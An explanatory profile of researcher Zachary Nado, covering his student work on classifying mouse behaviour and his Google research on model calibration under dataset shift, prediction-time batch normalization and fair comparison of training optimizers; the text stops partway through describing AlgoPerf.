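# Zachary Nado: career and research at Google Brain and Google DeepMind

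## Who is Zachary Nado, and how did he come to machine learning research?

Zachary Nado is a research engineer at Google DeepMind, where he works on pretraining Gemini, Google's family of large AI models. He graduated from Brown University in 2016 and did most of his published research at Google Brain, a team that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. Much of that research measures how well a neural network's confidence matches its accuracy, and most of the rest compares training algorithms.

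In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) produced a widely used test of model confidence, which matters to people who have to decide when to trust an AI system. They had in mind uses such as medical imaging and self-driving cars, where a system can abstain from a decision when its confidence is low, but a confident mistake goes unchecked. Nado later helped build AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly competing training algorithms bring a network to a fixed level of performance.

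The 2019 test concerns dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs on sunny summer photographs, and its owner then uploads pictures from a snowy night. The animals are still cats and dogs, but the images look different. Researchers call this kind of dataset shift covariate shift. A photograph of a horse is a harder problem, because neither available answer is right.

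Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of those days. A well-calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful, though. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving the same average probabilities for every case, like a forecaster who repeats the yearly rainfall odds each morning.

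In training, an optimizer is the rule that uses gradients (the slope of the error with respect to each weight) to decide in which direction and by how much to change each weight. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen outside those updates. A bad hyperparameter can make a good optimizer look poor, just as the wrong oven temperature can spoil a good bread recipe.

### Brown University and the mouse videos

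Nado studied computer science and applied mathematics at Brown University, according to his Google staff page, *Zachary Nado*. The page also describes his work as a student in the laboratory of Thomas Serre, who studies vision in machines and in the brain. The lab was developing software to watch laboratory mice and record when they ate, slept or groomed. Brown University's *Meeting of the minds leads to brain science technology venture* (2016) lists "computer science alumnus Zack Nado" among the developers, alongside the postdoctoral researcher Sven Eberhardt and the engineer Youssef Barhomi. Serre and other colleagues had published a first version in 2010, before Nado joined the project.

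Software of this kind needs many labelled examples. Nado wrote in his honors thesis, *Deep Recurrent and Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Behavior Classification*, that each minute of mouse video took twenty-five minutes of human work to label. He led a team of six that designed a web tool to let people in different places stream videos and mark what was happening frame by frame. The tool began as a simple video player and grew into a large part of the lab's infrastructure. Ecologists used it to label interactions between wild birds, and neuroscientists used it on eye-tracking data from patients with epilepsy.

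In the thesis, which Erik Sudderth advised and Serre read, Nado set out to replace the lab's older classification system. That system first separated the mouse from its background. This step could fail if someone moved the cage or changed the lighting, and a person often had to retune it by hand. The problem is a plain case of dataset shift, though Nado did not use the term. He used a convolutional network instead, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, so it can detect a feature wherever it appears. The network assigned each frame to one of nine actions, such as drinking, sniffing or rearing.

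Resting and eating from the hand each made up more than a quarter of the data, while drinking and walking each made up less than 1%. Nado therefore scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each action, so that it could not score well by getting only the common actions right. The best model combined the video frames with motion features and started from weights that another network had learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It reached 83.6%, compared with roughly 80% for the older system and 78.2% for the same design with random starting weights.

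The margin over the older system is small. The published score for that system covered eight actions rather than nine, and Nado reported each new model's results from the point in training when its validation score peaked, which tends to inflate results. Human annotators agreed with one another only about 80% of the time, which also left little room to show improvement. The practical gains were clearer, as the new model processed a minute of video in about twelve seconds, eight times faster than the old system, and needed no manual retuning.

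Nado expected two ideas to help, but neither did. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one frame to the next, peaked at 81.4%. Adding the mouse's position to the best model cut its score from 83.6% to 76.8%. Nado attributed this drop to the network overfitting by associating actions with particular places in the cage, which made it fail when mice did the same things elsewhere.

The thesis also contains a small study of training algorithms. One of the optimizers was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients so that a single batch of examples cannot swing the weights too far. In symbols, where w stands for the weights and v for the running sum, each update is

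v ← ξv − η × (average gradient over the batch)

w ← w + v

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ξ is the momentum, typically between 0.9 and 0.99. Both are hyperparameters. The other optimizer, RMSProp, also divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Nado found RMSProp much more effective, but he published curves for only two settings of each optimizer, too few to tell whether the difference came from the optimizers or the settings. He returned to this problem at Google. He also found that batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance over a batch of examples, sped up learning noticeably, and that four runs with different random starting weights gave visibly different results.

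His other student work was further from machine learning. Nado spent two college summers at Google working on search infrastructure, then interned on the software engineering team at SpaceX. He also belonged for three years to Brown Space Engineering, a student group that built a satellite small enough to hold in one hand. Around 90 students had been involved since 2011, according to Brown University's *Brown's student satellite to be deployed from ISS into orbit* (2018). The satellite, EQUiSat, carried four flashing LED beacons visible from the ground at night. It went up to the International Space Station in May 2018, nearly two years after Nado graduated. It worked almost without fault until it burned up in the atmosphere on 26 December 2020, according to Brown University's *14,000 loops around the Earth later, Brown student satellite ends its mission* (2020).

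### Google Brain and the first papers

The exact date Nado joined Google Brain is not public. His staff page doesn't give a starting date, and the earliest entries on his page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, are from 2018. By October of that year his papers listed his affiliation as Google Brain in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so he joined within about two years after graduating. Google Brain said its members "set their own research agenda", and his first two papers have little in common.

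One is a workshop paper about uncertainty, on which he is first author. Ordinary training ends with a single set of weights, although many other sets might fit the same data about as well and disagree about unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian approach keeps many plausible sets and averages their predictions, so that disagreement among them lowers the final confidence. Finding those sets is the expensive part. Langevin dynamics does it by adding random noise to each training update:

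w ← w − (ε/2) × gradient + √ε × noise

The gradient moves the weights towards a good fit, and the noise keeps them from settling there. If the step size ε is suitably small, the weights keep moving among plausible values, and the researcher collects samples as they move.

The same amount of noise does not suit every direction, because some changes to the weights barely affect the predictions while others ruin them. A matrix that describes this sensitivity can rescale both the gradient and the noise, but it needs a row and a column for every weight, which means a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Nado, Snoek and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Langevin dynamics that Exploit Neural Network Structure*, replaced it with K-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately and builds its part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. James Martens and Roger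 Grosse, who had introduced K-FAC in 2015, were co-authors. *Scalable Natural Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Practice* (2018) credits Nado's team with the proposal and explains that it was needed because earlier researchers had either used a cruder matrix that rescaled each weight on its own or proposed a full one that nobody could compute for a large network. Yu, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Stochastic Gradient Riemannian Langevin Dynamics in Non-Diagonal Metrics*, were still looking for computationally practical ways to go beyond the cruder matrix.

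The other 2018 paper, *AutoGraph* (Moldovan, Decker and colleagues), is about programming tools. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, ran fastest when a programmer first described the whole computation as a graph, which the library could then optimize and run on many kinds of hardware. Writing these graphs was awkward, especially where the next step depended on the data. AutoGraph rewrites ordinary Python into graph form. It turns each "if" statement or loop into a function call and decides what the call should do only when the program runs. If the condition is a plain Python true or false, Python handles it as usual, but if it is a tensor, the array type TensorFlow computes with, AutoGraph adds the choice to the graph.

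This convenience slowed programs only slightly. In a test that trained a single-layer network to recognize handwritten digits, AutoGraph ran about 624 training steps a second, compared with 647 for a graph that the researchers wrote by hand and 274 for TensorFlow's line-by-line mode. But if a programmer mistakenly supplied a Python true or false where a tensor belonged, the code never entered the graph, and there were few tools for detecting the mistake. AutoGraph became part of the default way to speed up code in TensorFlow 2.0, so it probably reached far more people than the workshop paper did. Nado is listed sixth of nine authors, which is evidence that he took part but not that he led the work. Tiark Rompf of Purdue University and Alexander Wiltschko of Google Brain were the corresponding authors.

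### The main collaborators

Five names recur in Nado's later papers, including D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. Sculley listed the same Google Brain office in Cambridge on *AutoGraph*. Snoek co-wrote the Langevin paper, and he, Sculley and Nado all listed Google Research on the 2019 confidence-test paper. Lakshminarayanan listed DeepMind on that paper, when it was a separate laboratory under the same parent company, and Google Brain on a 2020 paper with Nado. He gives the two employers in the same order in *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*.

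George Dahl and Justin Gilmer, also Google researchers, were involved mainly in the work on training. According to Google Research's page on Dahl, he was a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto and joined the Brain team in 2015, before Nado left Brown.

The dblp publication list, which runs to May 2025, includes six works by Nado with Lakshminarayanan, counting different versions of a paper as one work. Snoek is an author of all six. Nado also has six works with Gilmer, all with Dahl as an author. Snoek and Dahl appear together on only two of his works, both about searching for good hyperparameters. This suggests that Nado belonged to two circles of colleagues. The list does not show who managed whom, and the only formal group named on his staff page is Google Brain.

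## What did his work on model uncertainty find?

Neural networks become less accurate when the data changes, and Nado's work with Snoek, Lakshminarayanan and others found that their confidence becomes less reliable too. A network can seem well calibrated on familiar photographs but be badly overconfident on blurred ones. In the group's 2019 tests, averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks usually helped most. In 2020, Nado led work on a correction that needs much less computation, for networks that use batch normalization. Later research has made its limits clearer.

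### The 2019 benchmark

By 2019 researchers had many methods for estimating uncertainty, but no large comparison of how those methods behaved under dataset shift. Ovadia and colleagues, with Nado as fourth of nine authors, ran one. One of their main measures was expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

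expected calibration error = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of predictions in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.6. If 45 of the 60 are correct, accuracy in that bin is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. If 24 of the 40 are correct, accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

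Now suppose the images become blurry and the correct answers fall to 30 and 16, while the confidence stays the same. The accuracies are now 0.5 and 0.4, so the gaps are 0.4 and 0.2, and the error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. The benchmark tested for this kind of failure, in which accuracy drops without a matching drop in confidence.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, so the researchers also reported the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It rewards forecasts that are informative as well as calibrated. Lower is better on both measures.

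The simplest method in the comparison was an ordinary network that takes the probability of its top answer as its confidence. The others were:

- **Temperature scaling** divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 2 and 0, confidence in "cat" is 88% when T is 1 and 73% when T is 2. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy does too. Researchers choose T using validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training.
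- **Deep ensembles** average the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. The main experiments used ten.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** switches off random parts of one network, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results.
- **Stochastic variational inference** is a Bayesian method that learns a range of plausible values for each weight.
- **Last-layer versions** save computation by applying dropout or variational inference only at the end of the network.

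The image tests used handwritten digits from MNIST, small photographs in ten classes from CIFAR-10, and photographs in a thousand classes from ImageNet. The researchers rotated and shifted the digits. They applied 16 types of corruption to the photographs, including blur, at five intensities each, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. For text, they trained a network on ten newsgroup topics, then tested it on ten other topics and on unrelated sentences. The last main task was predicting clicks on online ads, using 37 million examples. They simulated shift in the ad data by replacing more and more of the categorical entries with random ones.

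Every method's confidence estimates got worse as the data shifted. The appendix gives numerical results for three of the datasets, and the table below shows the medians across their corrupted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier | CIFAR-10: calibration error | ImageNet: Brier | ImageNet: calibration error | Ad clicks: Brier | Ad clicks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.385 | 0.097 |
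| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.113 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.366 | 0.100 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.373 | 0.085 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.379 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | not run | not run | 0.512 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 | 0.396 | 0.127 |

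Ensembles had the best median Brier score on all three datasets, but dropout had a slightly lower median calibration error on CIFAR-10 and a clearly lower one on ad clicks. On photographs, ensembles had the largest advantage under heavy corruption. At the 75th percentile, where only a quarter of the corrupted versions were worse, the ensembles' calibration error on ImageNet was 0.053, compared with 0.109 for dropout and 0.164 for the ordinary network.

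Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data and under mild shift, but stopped working as the shift grew. On ImageNet, its calibration error rose from 0.031 at the 25th percentile to 0.129 at the 75th. This makes sense because the method uses a single number, T, which is chosen on familiar data and stays fixed when the images change. On ad clicks, its Brier score was slightly worse than with no correction. Checking calibration only on data like the training set could therefore miss how poorly a model is calibrated under shift.

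MNIST was the exception to the ranking. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary digits but did best by a wide margin once the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. The researchers struggled to make it work on larger problems, and it did very badly at predicting ad clicks. They concluded that the order of methods on MNIST does little to predict their order on other datasets. This matters because many researchers try new ideas first on MNIST, which is small and convenient.

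An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might have come from size alone. The researchers tested this by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. The larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and heavy shift, which suggests that the advantage came from averaging separate networks. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did better still, but about five networks gave most of the gain. Five networks still need five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage.

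Even ensembles were often confident in wrong predictions. In another test, the researchers trained networks to recognize ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then gave them sequences from both those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or higher were correct.

### Prediction-time batch normalization

The next paper asked why confidence fails under shift and whether a network could correct itself without retraining. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, traced part of the problem to batch normalization. For a value x in one of the network's internal channels (one channel might respond to vertical edges, for example), with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the calculation is

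rescaled value = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. During training, the network computes μ and σ from each batch of examples. It also keeps running averages of them, and normally uses those averages for predictions after training.

The stored averages can be wrong for new data. Suppose a channel had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, but has mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on a batch of snowy photographs. Ignoring ε, the old statistics turn a value of 5 into (5 − 0) / 1 = 5, which is far outside the usual range, so later layers receive an input unlike those they handled in training. Statistics from the new batch turn it into (5 − 3) / 2 = 1, which is within the usual range. Prediction-time batch normalization replaces the old statistics with the new batch's throughout the network. It needs no labels or retraining, and the researchers described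 it as a one-line code change.

They also tested this explanation. As corruption pushed the values near the end of a network further from their training range, Brier scores got worse, and the new statistics brought the values back. The researchers had to correct the whole network, because using new statistics only in the last normalization layer gave worse results than no correction.

The main result was a mean corruption error of 60.28% on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet. This measure divides a network's errors on each type of corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios. A score of 60.28% therefore means the network made roughly three-fifths as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassified 60% of the images. It was the best result the researchers knew of for a network without extra data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images)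 or other changes to training. The method also worked well in combination with ensembles.

One drawback is that the system needs a batch of examples, and its prediction for one photograph can depend on the others in the batch. About 100 examples were enough in the tests, and larger batches added little. The researchers could also compute the statistics once, from the first batch of a given kind of corruption, and reuse them with only slightly worse results. This removes the dependence on later batches only while conditions stay the same.

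Results were mixed for pretrained networks. The new statistics did worse than the stored ones on a network trained with 300 million additional images. Nado and colleagues suggested that such a large collection already contained many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics held more useful information than a small batch could provide.

The method was also weaker on more natural shifts. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, it cut a single network's accuracy from 62.02% to 58.32%, although calibration error improved from 0.085 to 0.065. For an ensemble, both measures got worse. The stored statistics still described these photographs well, so replacing them with estimates from 100 or so images added noise and brought little benefit. The method is therefore most useful when many inputs share the same distortion, such as a dirty camera lens, and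 users would need a way to tell when they do.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time, and Nado's paper credits theirs as concurrent work. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), they cut the mean corruption error of a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, from 76.7% to 62.2%. The idea of recomputing batch statistics for new data was already known from research on adapting networks from one kind of data to another.

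Schneider and colleagues also had a remedy for small batches, which was to mix the old and new statistics. They gave the training statistics the weight of N imaginary examples, so for a batch of n real ones

mixed mean = (N × old mean + n × new mean) / (N + n)

With N = 16, a batch of eight images and the means from the example above, the mixed mean is (16 × 0 + 8 × 3) / 24 = 1. With mixing, even a single image reduced the error from 76.7% to 71.4%. Their results also support Nado's finding about pretraining, because the benefit disappeared for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and the largest of these did slightly worse with the new statistics.

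### Shared code and larger collaborations

Methods are hard to compare fairly when every paper uses different code and different amounts of tuning. To make this easier, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) released *Uncertainty Baselines*, a shared collection that at release covered 19 methods on 9 tasks, with 83 working combinations of the two. The tasks involved photographs, toxic comments and signs of diabetic eye disease in retinal scans. The team supplied tested code, trained networks (checkpoints) and records of their experiments so that other researchers wouldn't have to rebuild well-tuned baselines. They made no claim in the paper about which method is best. They left the labels off their example plot of eight methods to discourage readers from ranking them, and referred readers to online leaderboards instead.

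Nado was also one of many authors on a study of why networks that look equally good can behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in their random seed. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A developer who saw only the ordinary test results would therefore have to choose a copy without knowing how well it handled pixelated images. Two copies of an eye-disease model also had nearly identical calibration on four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

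Ensembles require running several networks, which motivated SNGP, a method that tries to get good uncertainty estimates from just one. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) argued that a network's confidence should fall as an input gets further from the training data. Ordinary networks often fail at this because they can map very different inputs to almost the same internal values. SNGP limits how much each layer can distort distances and replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from known examples. It improved on other single-network methods in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Nado was seventh of ten authors, and the team released its code through Uncertainty Baselines.

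*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which has 26 authors including Nado, applied these ideas to large pretrained models for images and text. It tested reliability with 10 types of task on 40 datasets. A larger single model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones that needed about the same amount of computation, so size mattered more than the 2019 experiment had suggested. On text, Plex improved calibration by roughly 3% over an unmodified model. The text tasks had fixed answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another, so they don't show whether a chatbot's confidence matches the accuracy of what it writes.

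### What later work found

Deep ensembles still do well on the kind of test that Ovadia and colleagues designed. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) followed the 2019 protocol and measured calibration error on CIFAR-10 photographs at the highest level of corruption. The error was 0.206 for a deep ensemble, 0.251 for dropout and 0.323 for a single network. But *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that an ensemble of five graph neural networks, which work on data about connected items such as users of a website, gave little improvement over a single model, with or without shift.

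Researchers agree less about substitutes that need fewer computing resources. In BatchEnsemble, which Plex also used, the members of an ensemble share one set of weights, and each member rescales them with two short lists of numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1 million plus 4 × 2,000, or 1,008,000. In the 2026 test on corrupted photographs, its calibration error was 0.308, hardly better than a single network's. Zamyatin and colleagues found a likely reason in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, where the members had almost identical weights and nearly always gave the same answers, leaving little to gain from averaging them. Zamyatin's team acknowledged that the inventors of BatchEnsemble had reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

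Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, using tabular data and time series. BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles overall and clearly beat dropout. On one shifted dataset, its typical prediction error was about 0.18, the same as a deep ensemble's, while a single network's was about 0.54. But the part of its uncertainty that comes from disagreement among members rose only to 0.073, compared with 0.386 for the deep ensemble. This fits the finding on photographs that BatchEnsemble's members are too alike, though here the similarity did little harm to the predictions. Whether the saving is worthwhile probably depends on the task, so it makes sense to check how much the members disagree before relying on them.

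Recomputing batch statistics has become a standard part of test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a trained model to the data it receives in use. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls it a common strategy and reports that it still improved results over fixed training statistics. Its main weakness is still that it needs a suitable batch. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that models with batch normalization were less stable when a batch mixed several kinds of shift, contained few examples or had an uneven mix of classes. If every photograph in a batch shows a cat, the statistics reflect the cats as well as the weather. Models that normalize each example separately were more stable.

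Small batches also cause problems for newer systems. *CAMA* (2026), a method for adapting models that handle both images and text, includes a correction for small batches. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the correction raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points with batches of 16 and by 7.0 points with batches of four. Without it, results with batches of four also varied widely from run to run. A 2026 survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, notes that many studies use batches of 200 on this kind of data and says that depending on batch size is unrealistic when a system is in use.

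Changing conditions make calibration harder still. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tracked one fixed model as its inputs moved through 15 types of corruption and found that its calibration error varied substantially. The first and last 1,000 examples both had an error of about 20%, but their patterns of confidence and accuracy were very different, so a correction fitted to the first group would not suit the last. Temperature scaling had shown the same weakness in 2019. Collecting validation data from the new conditions would fix the problem only until the conditions changed again.

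## What did his work on training algorithms find?

A new optimizer can look better than an old one only because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Nado and his colleagues found that uneven tuning explained several published rankings, which changed or disappeared when they tuned every optimizer properly. The group had already seen the value of careful comparison in the 2019 uncertainty benchmark. The group also built AlgoPerf, a competition that treats tuning as part of the training algorithm.

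### Why tuning can decide the winner

Suppose optimizer A reaches 25% error at any reasonable setting, while optimizer B reaches 20% at one setting in twenty and 30% at the others. If a researcher tries one random setting of each, A wins 95% of the time. If the researcher tries 50 settings of each, B wins about 92% of the time, because the chance of missing its good setting on every try is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Both results are correct, but they mean little unless the researcher also reports how many settings were tried.

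Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, tested how much this matters in practice. Nado was third of six authors. They began with the fact that some optimizers contain others as special cases. SGD with momentum becomes plain SGD if the momentum is set to zero, so with enough tuning it should never do worse. The same is true of Adam and momentum, though it is harder to see. Leaving out a small correction for the early steps, Adam's update is

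w ← w − α × m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Most people treat ε as a safeguard against division by zero and leave it at about 10⁻⁸. Suppose √v is 0.1 for one weight and 0.001 for another. With the usual ε, Adam divides the second weight's average gradient by a number 100 times smaller, which gives that weight a relatively larger step. If ε is 1,000, Adam divides both by almost exactly 1,000. With a suitably larger learning rate, it then behaves like SGD with momentum.

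In theory, an optimizer should never do worse than its special cases, but the right settings might be too hard to find in practice. To test this, Choi and colleagues tuned six optimizers on three image tasks and one language task, with 50 or 100 trials for each. No optimizer did worse than its special cases by more than the margin of error. On the language task, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target, while on one of the image tasks the choice of optimizer hardly mattered. The best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across the four tasks, so leaving it at the default could seriously hurt performance.

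The team also repeated two earlier comparisons in which Adam had lost. In 2017, Ashia Wilson and colleagues had reported that Adam and RMSProp gave worse test error than SGD on image recognition. Choi and colleagues got the same result when they tuned only the learning rate. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. The other comparison came from DeepOBS, a benchmark led by Frank Schneider, who later worked on AlgoPerf with Nado. Adam had lost to momentum there, but it won when the team tuned all the optimizer's hyperparameters.

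The study used only one batch size per task, and the researchers chose their final search ranges after preliminary runs, drawing on experience they could not measure. Their findings apply most directly to people who can run tens or hundreds of trials.

### Batch size and a simple model of training

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so training needs fewer steps. A network that needs 8,000 steps with batches of 100 might need 4,000 with batches of 200 and 2,000 with batches of 400. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, the gains shrink, and doubling the batch again might save only a few hundred steps. Adding more processors is an easy way to handle larger batches, but past the critical batch size much of the extra computation is wasted.

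Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, studied how the optimizer affects this limit. Nado was third of eight authors. They replaced the neural network with a noisy quadratic model, in which the error is a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. For a direction with curvature h, each step of plain SGD with batch size B is

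w ← (1 − αh)w + α√(c/B) × noise

where c is the amount of noise in the gradient. The first term moves w towards the bottom of the bowl at zero, and the second keeps knocking it away. After many steps, the expected error in that direction settles at

αc / (2B(2 − αh))

A higher learning rate speeds up early progress but leaves more error at the end, and a larger batch reduces that remaining error.

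Preconditioning rescales the gradient to account for differences in curvature. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the learning rate is 0.5. Each step of plain SGD halves the distance to the minimum in the steep direction but reduces it by only 0.5% in the shallow one. Dividing each gradient component by its curvature halves both distances, but it also multiplies the noise in the shallow direction by 100. A larger batch can average out that noise, so training gets the full benefit of the faster progress. This is why preconditioning raises the critical batch size.

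The researchers tested the model's predictions on five types of neural network. As predicted, momentum helped at large batch sizes but not at small ones. Adam, which preconditions each weight separately, could use larger batches than momentum. K-FAC, the richer approximation from Nado's 2018 paper on Langevin dynamics, had the largest critical batch size in every case. Keeping a running average of the weights also saved steps, mainly with small batches. The model also predicted that momentum would help less when combined with preconditioning, but this happened in only some of the networks.

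The simple model runs in seconds, while careful experiments on real networks can take weeks or months. But the model leaves out overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also measured training in steps rather than time, and a K-FAC step takes more computation than an SGD step, so fewer steps do not always mean faster training.

### The large-batch optimizers LARS and LAMB

Other researchers thought that very large batches called for new optimizers. Yang You and colleagues introduced LARS, a modification of momentum, in 2017 and LAMB, a modification of Adam, in 2019. Both rescale the update separately for each layer of the network. LARS became the standard choice for training ResNet-50 in MLPerf, a competition between computer systems. You's team used LAMB to train the language model BERT with batches of up to 65,536 examples, and claimed that Adam could not match it with batches larger than 16,384.

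*A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) showed that the older optimizers could match the newer ones. Nado was first author and shared equal credit with Justin Gilmer. The team trained ResNet-50 with Nesterov momentum, a common variant of SGD with momentum, and BERT with Adam. The BERT scores below are F1 scores on a question-answering test, where higher is better.

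| Task | Batch size | Steps | Specialised optimizer | Standard optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32,768 | 2,512 | LARS: 75.97% accuracy | Nesterov: 75.97% accuracy |
| BERT | 32,768 | 15,625 | LAMB: 91.48 | Adam: 91.58 |
| BERT | 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | LAMB: 90.58 | Adam: 91.04 |
| BERT | 65,536 | 7,818 | no result | Adam: 90.46 |

The ResNet-50 figures are medians over 50 runs. LARS reached the competition's target of 75.9% in 35 of them, and Nesterov momentum did so in 34. Reaching these results took a long series of tuning experiments, partly because the LARS code contained several helpful tricks that had little to do with LARS. One was to leave certain weights out of regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights.

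The learning rate schedule alone could have determined whether LARS or Nesterov momentum scored higher. Both optimizers used warmup, which starts with a low learning rate and raises it gradually. When the rate rose in a straight line, LARS scored 75.97% and Nesterov momentum 75.79%. When it rose along a curve, LARS scored 75.69% and Nesterov momentum 75.92%. A researcher who tuned the schedule for one optimizer and reused it for the other would have found that the first scored higher.

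Flaws in the code had probably hurt the earlier Adam results on BERT. The version of Adam that You's team used left out the correction for early steps, and the learning rate jumped when warmup ended. Nado and colleagues found the faulty schedule in more than 3,000 copies of the BERT code on GitHub.

You's team had also defended LARS and LAMB with mathematical guarantees about how quickly they converge. Nado's team showed that Adam satisfies a guarantee similar to LAMB's, and pointed out that all these guarantees rely on unrealistic assumptions. They did not claim that Nesterov momentum was better than LARS, and left open whether rescaling each layer is useful for other reasons. LARS had lower accuracy than Nesterov momentum on the training images but about the same on new ones, so it may work partly by reducing overfitting. The evidence covers only two tasks, but these were the main ones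 people had used to justify the new optimizers.

### Warmup, curvature and tools for tuning

Warmup also helps to explain why training sometimes fails. In the quadratic model, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − αh, so if α is greater than 2/h, every step overshoots and ends further from the bottom. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021), which Nado co-authored, found that good settings let a network avoid or escape regions of high curvature early in training. Warmup improved stability as much as batch normalization or several special ways of choosing the starting weights. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes a small change to an image network that raised its highest starting curvature from 32 to 1,052. That would cut the largest stable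 learning rate for plain gradient descent from about 0.06 to 0.002. The network's error with Nesterov momentum rose from 3.8% to 7.3%, but 1,000 steps of warmup brought it back to 3.8%. With AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step, the error stayed at about 4% after the change. AdamW therefore looked much better than Nesterov momentum when Nesterov momentum was used without warmup, but slightly worse when it was used with warmup.

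Nado also co-wrote init2winit, a codebase for research on starting weights, optimizers and tuning, which his team used for the LARS experiments. In 2023 he published the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* with Varun Godbole, George Dahl, Justin Gilmer and Christopher Shallue. It recommends starting with a simple setup and improving it in small rounds, each with one clear question. To find out whether more layers help, for example, a researcher would vary the number of layers and retune the learning rate each time, since the best rate may change. Other settings can stay fixed, but the conclusion may then depend on them. After each round, the researcher checks that the best settings are not at the edge of the search range, looks at the training curves, and adopts a change only if the improvement is larger than the usual variation between runs.

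### How AlgoPerf works

The 2021 paper ended with a call for a standard competition between training algorithms. The result was AlgoPerf, developed by a working group at MLCommons, the organization behind MLPerf. Nado was third of 25 authors on the 2023 AlgoPerf paper and one of its four corresponding authors.

An entry has to train several networks on the same hardware, originally a machine with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs. Each task, or workload, fixes the data, the network and a target score. The first version had eight workloads: two each for image classification and speech recognition, and one each for translation, predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting the properties of molecules. Entrants can change how the algorithm updates the weights, chooses examples and sets the batch size.

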